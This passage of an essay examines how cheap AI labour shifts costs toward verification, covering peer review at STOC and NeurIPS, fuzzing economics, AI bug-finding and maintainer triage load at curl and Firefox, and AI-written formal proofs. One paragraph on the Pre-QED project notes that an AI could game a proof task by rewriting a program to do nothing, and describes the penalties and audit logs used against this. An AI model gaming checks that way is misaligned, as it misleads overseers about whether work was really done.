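Early responses to the model mostly passed on its conclusions without testing them. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, called it a "fun paper" and summarised the case for moving human effort into verification. In *The Verification Shift* (2026), published by the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, the economists Matthias Fahn and Jie Gong take a more qualified position. They think AI can sometimes verify AI where people can define correctness precisely, but that strategy, policy and software design depend too much on context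 for this. Buying more expert hours doesn't guarantee more checking, because, as they point out, a reviewer paid mainly for speed will tend to approve everything.

### Where the next generation of checkers comes from

People usually learn to check work by first doing it themselves. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies are removing this training when they give junior work to AI, and call the result the "missing junior loop". In the simple version of their model, a profession's experience S grows through practice and fades at a rate d:

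yearly change in S = practice − d × S

The stock settles at practice/d, where the two terms balance. Suppose that each year a profession gains one unit of experience from routine work and loses 5% of its stock as people forget things or retire. Its stock will settle at 20 units. If AI takes over 80% of the routine work, the stock eventually falls to 4 units, and verification costs five times as much at the same wage. The decline is slow, so after ten years the profession still has about 13.7 units, and verification costs about 46% more than before.

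These numbers are invented, and the result depends on holding the wage fixed. Elsewhere in the paper, the wage rises faster than experience, so a less experienced expert is cheaper per check. The formula also assumes that experts gain experience only by doing the work or practising on simulated cases, but a junior who spends years finding an AI system's mistakes presumably learns something too. However, Fahn and Gong warn against treating verification as a junior task, because a checker has to understand the work well enough to challenge it.

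Catalini and colleagues suggest simulated practice as the main remedy, and they expect AI to make it much better. They also argue that AI can learn to do anything a simulator can reproduce perfectly, so simulations can bring people up to the frontier of current knowledge but not beyond it. Experienced reviewers face a related problem, the "codifier's curse", in which their corrections become training data for the systems that may replace them.

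The evidence so far concerns jobs more than expertise. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mainly replaces people's work, while employment held steady or grew where it mainly supports their judgement. This fits the first step of the argument, that companies need fewer juniors, but it will take years to see whether there are fewer good reviewers as a result. A 2019 study of robotic surgery by Matthew Beane, which they also cite, comes closer to showing how expertise could be lost. Trainee surgeons who got less practice because of the robots had to find unofficial ways to learn essential skills.

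### Programmers who review AI's code

One would expect the bottleneck to appear first in software, since AI now writes so much of it. In early 2025, the research nonprofit METR ran the best-known experiment, a randomised trial with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026), they took about 19% longer when they could use AI tools, largely because of time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Those tools were much weaker than today's. The 19% also includes activities other than reviewing, and it doesn't show whether the finished code had more or fewer faults.

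*GDPval* found a similar pattern in office tasks, where most of the saving disappeared once experts had reviewed and redone the work. Better models should mean less redoing, but they don't shorten the time it takes to read the work unless the reader starts to trust it and reads less.

Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article from MIT's business school, reports that AI already produces more code than reviewers can realistically audit and that companies often ship it anyway. Short review times can therefore mean that the code is good or that reviewers have given up, and only counting the faults found later would show which. Some projects still have a person make every decision. In Adventures in Nodeland's *The Economics of Judgment* (2026), a maintainer of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, describes reviewing thousands of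 proposed changes in which AI handled the code and the maintainer made the final decisions.

### Twice as many papers at STOC

Scientific conferences offer better numbers because they count submissions. They also show why shared checking is valuable. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to rely on it has to reconstruct it. At a conference, a few reviewers do some of this work for everyone else.

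The number of reviewers can grow with the number of papers, because authors can also review. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that submissions to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence roughly doubled to nearly 29,000, with 75,000 authors, while the reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people. There were more reviewers per paper than the year before, though the figures don't cover how experienced they were. Relying on authors to review stops working if AI lets each author write many more papers.

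The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced new rules for its 2027 edition to limit the growth in submissions. The committee explains in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem or why anyone cares about it. The two previous editions each received about 800 submissions, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665, or about 17 for each of the 99 committee members, who also have to discuss them. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also grew, from 12,000 to 20,000 to 60,000 in three editions.

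These figures don't show how much of the growth is due to AI, or how many of the additional papers are bad. The committee does expect many more mediocre ones, because newcomers may not know what standard STOC requires. Its rules mostly put limits and costs on authors:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions, which ties the number of papers to the number of people.
- Authors give their names, so that they have to stand behind the work.
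- All submissions are public, which discourages unfinished drafts.
- An author must present the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.

Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Public submissions make this easier, because reviewers can put a paper into an AI system without breaching confidentiality. A change of rules removed this limit on access without any change in the price of labour.

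The video tests the author more than the theorem. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the author to be visible and to do the talking, and don't allow the video to supply a proof missing from the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, since 1,665 of them at 25 minutes each would last nearly 700 hours. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits, so a correct and important proof could be rejected. The committee accepts that risk because STOC is also a meeting, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions is of little use to the audience.

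The machine-learning conference NeurIPS also shifted some of the burden to authors in 2026. Its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, used a commercial detector that flagged 273 of 969 submissions as substantially AI-written. NeurIPS (2026) required authors whose papers showed significant AI involvement to provide an audit trail as evidence that they had followed its policy. The detector tests only whether AI wrote the text, so a flagged paper may still be sound.

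Burdens of this kind can fall on the wrong people. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on a long-running blog in the field, supports much of the new approach but raises the concern that the videos will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers, and that the five-paper limit will hurt students with prolific advisors. The post also concludes that faking the video with AI would be prohibitively expensive, "at least for now".

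## Software testing and the search for bugs

Software testing needs no site visits, so it should gain more from cheap labour than house inspection does. Since 2025, AI systems have made bugs much cheaper to find. But finding a bug protects users only after someone has assessed the report, fixed the program and installed the fix on users' computers. The cost of these steps has fallen much less.

### What a test can show

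A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the specification. A failure reveals a bug, but a pass shows only that the program works on that input. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a computer that tries a billion per second would need about 585 years to test them all. Money alone could solve this problem, since 585 computers could finish in a year, but if the function added three such numbers, the same computers would need more than four billion years. A web browser accepts pages of practically any length, so nobody could test one on every input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, which is true of all but the smallest programs. Only a proof covers every input at once, and even attempting one often exposes bugs.

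Since testers can't try everything, they need a good way of choosing what to try. Fuzzing leaves most of the choice to chance. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, define it as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs, which may be malformed. For a program that displays images, a typical fuzzer works like this:

1. The tester supplies a few ordinary image files.
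2. The fuzzer picks one and changes it at random, for instance by flipping some bits or deleting a block.
3. It runs the program on the changed file and records which parts of the code the program executes.
4. If the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for more changes.
5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file so that a programmer can reproduce the failure.

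The fourth step lets the fuzzer work deeper into the program, as Böhme and Cadar (2020) explain in *Fuzzing*. Testers usually add sanitizers, which are checks inside the program that stop it when, for example, it reads memory it shouldn't.

Fuzzing is cheap because nobody has to work out the right result for each file. The fuzzer checks only that the program doesn't crash or misuse memory, so it misses bugs that produce a wrong result without a crash, such as one that makes an image viewer show every picture upside down.

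### The price of the next bug

By 2020, Google was fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked what someone in Google's position would gain from buying many more machines. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They counted crashes and known vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit) and measured how much code the fuzzers reached.

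"Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery" concludes that a tester with twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time. With 512 machines instead of one, a set of crashes that had taken almost six hours to find would take under a minute. But to find more bugs in the same time, the tester has to multiply the number of machines for each additional bug, perhaps doubling it, so the number of machines grows exponentially with the number of bugs.

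Böhme and Falk simulated 512 machines by taking recordings from single machines and dividing all the times by 512, which assumes that the machines would cooperate perfectly. The proportional speed-up for known bugs follows almost automatically from this method, so the more informative result is that finding new bugs requires exponentially more machines. Real machines would probably do worse. In a preliminary experiment, 32 fuzzers that didn't share their useful inputs did little better than 32 fuzzers that ignored code coverage.

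New bugs cost so much because some are far harder to hit than others. If a random input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ, then n inputs all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and the expected number of bugs found is

S(n) = the sum, over all bugs, of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

With a million inputs, a fuzzer will almost certainly find a bug that one input in a thousand triggers, and has a 63% chance of finding a one-in-a-million bug. With a hundred million inputs, it will almost certainly find the one-in-a-million bug, and has a 63% chance of finding a one-in-a-hundred-million bug. The gain from the hundredfold increase therefore depends on how many bugs lie between those two rates. If each bug is half as likely to be triggered as the next most common one, there are six or seven.

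Suppose the first bug in a program costs $10 to find, each further bug costs twice as much as the last, and the owner will pay up to $10,000 to find one. Now suppose testing becomes 100 times cheaper.

| | Old price | 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first bug | $10 | $0.10 |
| Bugs worth finding | 10 | 17 |
| Cost of the last of them | $5,120 | $6,554 |
| Total spending | $10,230 | $13,107 |

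The original ten bugs now cost about $102 to find, but the owner spends more than before because seven more bugs have become worth finding. The owner leaves the eighteenth in the program because finding it would cost $13,107. The lower price buys much more in programs that nobody has tested, where the old budget is now enough to find the first ten bugs in a hundred programs instead of one.

The law holds only if a few bugs are easy to hit and many are very hard. If all remaining bugs were equally hard, a hundredfold increase could find nearly all of them at once. Böhme and Falk's measurements mostly fit the uneven pattern, though for some programs extra machines helped even less. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. The XML library libxml2 was an exception because the fuzzer suddenly began reaching new code faster well into a long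 run, then settled into a second straight line.

### AI systems that read the code

In August 2025, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems had to find and repair bugs in real C and Java programs without human help. *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the competition, calls it the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis. The organisers had planted 70 bugs in 54 million lines of code, so they could count the ones the systems missed. Nobody can do this for an ordinary program, because its full set of bugs is unknown.

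According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the competing systems together found 54 of the planted bugs (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), averaging 45 minutes per repair. DARPA elsewhere gives 86% and 68%, apparently because it divides by 63, the number of challenges according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The systems also found 18 bugs that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for these.

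DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task and compares this with the rewards companies pay for bug reports, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a successful task could be a demonstration of a bug, a repair or an assessment of a report, and several teams could succeed on the same bug. Computing and AI models cost $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different bugs, planted or real. That is within the range of the rewards, and it leaves out the cost of building the systems. A company that ran only one system would avoid the duplicated work, though it might also find fewer bugs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists, now competing for bonus prizes, had found another 83 vulnerabilities in real software.

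Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla credits Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had at first made available only to selected organisations, with finding 271 of these. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, although an attacker would usually have to combine several such bugs to get through the browser's layers of defence.

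Mozilla had tried auditing code with AI models such as GPT-4 before, but the audits raised too many false alarms to be useful. The newer systems can write and run a test for each suspected bug, so they can discard false alarms before a person sees them. This works well for crashes and memory errors, because running the program shows whether the bug is real. Mozilla's account doesn't include the price of the search, but more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases.

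### Whether reasoning escapes the exponential cost

Some of the Firefox bugs were 15 or 20 years old. Fuzzers had missed another for years. A tiny web page could trigger it, but the page had to contain a table with more than 65,535 rows, the most that a 16-bit counter can hold. A fuzzer making random changes has almost no chance of producing such a table, whereas someone reading the code who notices the small counter can write the test straight away. Bugs that a fuzzer would very rarely find may thus be easy for a reader to find, so the old probabilities no longer apply. Böhme and Falk recommended smarter fuzzers over more machines.

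The effort AI needs to find each new bug may still grow exponentially, though different bugs may be the hard ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI reviewers, doubling the budget each time and counting the new bugs. The closest thing to evidence comes from curl, an open-source program and code library for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, reports in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that earlier AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. When someone then ran Mythos on curl's 178,000 lines of code in May, it found one minor vulnerability and about twenty other bugs. Stenberg concluded that the earlier tools had found the easier bugs and that new ones were slowly becoming harder to find. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Aisle also considers curl's easy bugs long gone.

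Hard bugs kept turning up, even though the earlier pattern seemed to fit the fuzzing law. The next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 for the year. We can't tell from these counts how quickly returns diminish, because more people were searching and their tools were improving. AI has clearly increased the number of bugs found for a given effort, and each better model may do so again, much as the fuzzer broke through to new code in libxml2. We don't yet know whether returns between these improvements diminish as steeply as they do in fuzzing.

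### Breaking HAWK in 60 hours

AI can also find faults in designs before anyone turns them into software. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would stay secure against quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when an Anthropic researcher used Mythos to analyse it. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the effort took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

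The estimated work needed to recover a secret key from the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK now needs keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of its appeal. Wetmore (2026) notes in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that HAWK's designers withdrew it.

The experts seem to have missed the weakness because of a budget limit that cheaper labour removed. The design was public, and they could in principle have found the weakness with more time. It is harder to say how much cheaper the AI was, because two years of review is not necessarily two years of full-time work, and the $100,000 is the price of a search that succeeded.

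The researchers could easily check the result by running the attack. Another of Anthropic's results was a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That attack takes far too much computation to run, so people had to check the reasoning instead. Mythos found the attack in about a week, but two researchers, who weren't cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

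### What happens to a bug report

HAWK's designers could simply withdraw it because nobody was using it yet. A bug in software that people already use has to go through several more steps. Somebody has to decide whether the report is right and how much it matters, which is called triage, and then repair the program, release the new version and get users to install it. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* includes some of this work in the cost of testing, which comes to roughly

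total cost = C + N × X + B × Y

Software testing has a setup cost, a cost for each test run and a cost for dealing with each bug found. If test runs become free, the cost of dealing with bugs remains, and it grows because cheaper searching finds more bugs.

By 22 May 2026, Mythos had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of 97 (6%) that the projects had patched, according to company figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches strange and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Timing may be part of the explanation, because the software industry usually allows 90 days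 before disclosing a vulnerability, as Anthropic points out, and most of these reports were probably newer than that. But Anthropic also blames a shortage of people to triage, report and patch the bugs, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

Maintainers, often volunteers, look after open-source projects. At curl, which has about 30 billion installations, a handful of them handle the security reports. Their first problem with AI was worthless reports. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) dissects one about a crash in a function that didn't exist, which included invented output from a debugging tool. Anyone could generate such a report with almost no effort and hope for one of curl's cash rewards, but a maintainer still had to check it. The project ended the rewards on 1 February 2026. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless reports had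 stopped being a problem by the time curl returned to its old reporting system in March. The models had also improved by then, so it isn't clear how much ending the rewards helped.

The good reports were harder to cope with. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. A maintainer has to verify each claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared, write a public notice and correspond with the sender. Stenberg says assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer, while the repair is usually quick. At six hours per report, one report a day takes 42 hours a week, compared with about nine at the 2024 rate.

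The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, knew of no harm from the pause but said it was too early to be sure.

In early November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one batch. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. Following the advice in one of the rejected reports would have created the weakness it warned about. As vulnerability reports, 40 of the 45 were false alarms, although all but four identified real bugs. To tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, the maintainers have to know how people use curl and decide which risks matter. They had recently tightened their definition of a vulnerability to exclude bugs that arise only from combinations of settings that nobody is likely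 to use. The maintainers have to choose such a rule themselves, although AI could help apply it.

When Stenberg wrote about the batch, 11 of the 41 real problems had still not been fixed. More money would help, and Stenberg has asked the companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers. According to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, Bank of America could afford to bring in 1,000 contractors to deal with the bugs that Mythos found. Projects can also spend less time on triage by accepting more unnecessary repairs. Mozilla treats certain memory errors as serious without working out whether an attacker could exploit them, which leaves its staff more time to find and fix bugs.

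### From a repair to a safe computer

Hendrix and Faler report that vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft alone fixed 622 in its July update. Each repair has to reach users in a new version, and some never do. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses research on repairs that developers made in a project's main code but never carried over to the version people use. These gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find, so cheaper checking also helps get repairs to users. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu operating system, has moved to a two-week update cycle because AI finds so many bugs.

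Faster releases don't help people who can't install them. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a meeting with a large US power infrastructure company that had found an outdated copy of curl's library on a Windows computer and wanted help upgrading it. The curl team couldn't upgrade it, because thousands of Windows applications include their own copy of the library and only whoever built that copy could safely replace it. The company already knew about the vulnerabilities, so more checking would not have helped. It needed to find out which application had installed the file and then get an update from that application's maker.

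Installing updates quickly can also break systems. In one week of November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, and Hendrix and Faler suggest that rushed patches caused them. An organisation that tests each update first is less likely to break its own systems, but stays vulnerable for longer.

### The same discount for attackers

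Attackers can use cheap AI too, and they have less work to do after finding a bug. An attacker who finds twenty bugs needs only one that works, while maintainers have to deal with all twenty.

Böhme and Falk's results suggest that defenders can still gain from cheap searching if they search first and fix what they find. In their example, Google moves from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million and finds five new critical bugs. Once Google has fixed these, an attacker using the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five. But if Google leaves the five unfixed, the attacker can find them with 2.5 million machines, or more slowly with fewer. Several people already report the same bugs to curl because they run the same tools, so an attacker could presumably find those bugs as well.

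A repair can help attackers because it shows them where the bug was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities are being exploited sooner after disclosure, which makes it more dangerous to release or install fixes slowly. Since 26 October, curl has nevertheless handled less serious vulnerabilities in public from the start, so that more people can help. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time, and keeps serious reports private for that reason.

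So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the vulnerabilities that AI finds. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026) cites a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who thought that AI was helping people more with finding vulnerabilities than with exploiting them. The 1% includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and many of the vulnerabilities were still new.

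## Machine-checked proofs of software and mathematics

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a system meets its specification. Unlike testing, it can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. Until recently it cost so much that hardly anyone outside research paid for it. AI now does most of the work of writing proofs, but somebody still has to decide what to prove and what to trust without proof.

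### Why a small program can check a hard proof

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are among the best known. The software breaks each proof down into elementary steps. A small part of it, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a few logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

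Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. The user defines a number a as even if a = 2m for some whole number m. The proof then goes like this:

1. By the definition, a = 2m and b = 2n.
2. Adding them gives a + b = 2m + 2n.
3. By the distributive law, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
4. Since m + n is a whole number, a + b is even by the definition.

To check the third line, the kernel puts 2, m and n into the distributive law and compares the result with what the user wrote. This takes no insight into why the step is useful, though insight matters when looking for the proof. If there are ten plausible moves at each of twenty steps, someone searching blindly faces 10^20 possible sequences, but the kernel has to check only the one that worked. The time needed to check a proof depends on its length, not on how hard it was to find.

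Machine-checked proof suits AI systems that make mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Catalini and colleagues feared that AI checkers would have the same blind spots as the AI they check. This worry doesn't apply to the kernel, because it is an ordinary program that follows fixed rules.

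### What a proof used to cost

The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, is the standard example of how much labour such proofs used to take. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code. Writing it had taken only about two person-years, but proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle. Kleppmann calculates that each line of code needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. CompCert, a verified C compiler, needed less proof for its size. Its proofs were eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs.

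Kleppmann argues that, for most systems, the bugs cost less than the proof that would eliminate them. Suppose a proof like seL4's costs $4 million, at $200,000 per person-year, and would prevent bugs that do $1 million of damage. The proof becomes worthwhile for society once its price falls to a quarter of that $4 million. But Kleppmann also notes that users bear most of the damage from bugs. If the developer bears only a tenth of it, they won't pay for the proof until its price falls to a fortieth of the original.

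In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification cheap enough to become mainstream. He also expected AI to increase demand for it, because people could skip reviewing AI-written code if it came with a proof. Eleven months later, Keles (2026) criticised how people use the term "formally verified" in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, but agreed that AI had made the practice mainstream.

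### From fuzz tests to theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked on this with Theorem, a formal-methods company. They avoided writing specifications by reusing fuzz harnesses, the short programs that pass a fuzzer's generated inputs to a library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the method:

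1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. Sanitizers inside the program turn memory errors into crashes.
2. Software combines this program with a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and the Rocq kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and has to prove a new theorem about the repaired version.

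An AI system could cheat at the last step by rewriting the program so that it does nothing and therefore can't crash. To discourage this, the project penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and logged all repairs for auditing.

The proofs cover 239 harnesses. Each theorem shows that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without memory errors or failed internal checks, however the modelled operating system responds. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026).

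Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof altogether. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. A line of C usually becomes several instructions, so these proofs are much longer than seL4's in proportion to the code. Yet most of them show only that a program doesn't crash, whereas the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. Some go further because their harnesses contain additional checks, for instance that compressing a file and decompressing it gives back the original.

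The two prices are therefore not directly comparable, because they are for different things. Still, most of these libraries had no proofs of any kind before, because expert labour was too expensive. The remaining cost is mainly computing. Lim and colleagues list the number of tokens used per proof as one of the things that must still fall before verification can become as routine as fuzzing.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

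Mathematicians face the same costs when they want a computer to check their proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, but two months later a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took a year to repair. The published proof has 129 pages and relies on decades of other people's results. Mathematicians expected it to take years to formalise the proof, which means rewriting it so that a proof assistant can check it.

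In August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic reports that they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion tokens of output. According to the company's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents usually checked that an intermediate statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

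Smaller projects need far fewer resources. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, the result that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

John D. Cook tried to put a number on the saving after OpenAI settled a long-standing question about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and published a Lean version of its proof. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, he starts from a rule of thumb of 2005, that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. He then supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. For OpenAI's 166-page paper this gives

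166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 person-hours

OpenAI needed 17 hours, and Cook concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. But the factor of 20 is a guess, and the comparison is between 132,800 hours of labour and 17 hours of elapsed time, during which many AI agents may have been working at once. A commenter on the post estimates, without giving a source, that OpenAI's computing cost $1 million to $2 million. If a mathematician costs $100 an hour, the human version would cost about $13 million, or roughly 7 to 13 times as much. Waiting time has probably fallen much more than price.

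Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a community effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, to look at Claude's proof. He writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which could run the check. To check such a proof, an outsider may need to borrow hardware from the company whose model wrote it.

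### Whether it is the right theorem

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem anyone intended. Buzzard gives a two-line example in Lean that defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it because it is well-formed.

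This error is harmless in the end, since nobody will manage to prove a false statement. The dangerous errors are those that make a theorem easier to prove. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a useless program that deletes every item can be proved to satisfy it, because an empty list is in order.

A more ordinary problem is that the checked proof may be of a different theorem from the paper's. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. Buzzard says that in around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think the results are wrong. But a reader who sees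 "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

An expert can usually read a formal statement and see whether it matches the intended theorem, but some statements are enormous. Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, the community's library of human-checked mathematics. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense, because a mistake in a definition would quite likely have made such a delicate theorem false.

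Software rarely offers that reassurance, because a weak specification is usually easier to satisfy than a strong one. Lim and colleagues show how this can happen with a fuzz harness for an invented library that reads data from a stream. The library's read function should never return more bytes than remain in the stream, but it compares each request with the stream's total size. The harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. At the first read, the remaining size equals the total size, so the mistake has no effect and the theorem about the harness is true. But if another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end, into memory it shouldn't access.

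Their remedy is a harness that can turn its input into any sequence of calls the library's rules allow. A proof about this harness covers every program that uses the library correctly. They had AI agents draft harnesses for 29 libraries, then checked the drafts by hand. Theorems about these harnesses are harder to prove, because the sequences can be arbitrarily long and earlier calls affect later ones, so the team has published them as a challenge.

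In the Rust programming language's standard library, far fewer functions have been checked against detailed specifications than for general errors. The library has about 34,000 functions. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a tool that automatically generated 16,748 harnesses, of which 11,970 passed checks for certain kinds of undefined behaviour, a category that includes many memory errors. Only 989 functions, about 3% of the library, passed a check against a contract, which is a formal description of what a function requires and what it must do.

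AI can also draft specifications, but people still need to check them. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) examines proofs that AI agents wrote about a C library. All six Rocq files passed the kernel, but one contract misdescribed what happens after an error, and the proofs relied on claims that the agent had assumed without proof, so they couldn't support a conclusion about the real library. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, which deals with a cryptographic proof, people spent most of their effort on the statements and definitions, over dozens of rounds of review. A full protocol can require someone to read a thousand lines of Lean, but the team found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

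Some software has no precise specification to compare the formal statement with. Python, one of the most popular programming languages, has no precise written definition, so in practice it is whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean and test each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything. They have covered about 16% of the code so far and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of these bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory, which is wrong under any definition. When odd behaviour does no such damage, Python's maintainers have to decide whether it is a bug.

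### What a proof takes on trust

A proof of a program depends on the specification, the checker and the model of the machine. Together these make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to guarantee that the program behaves as intended.

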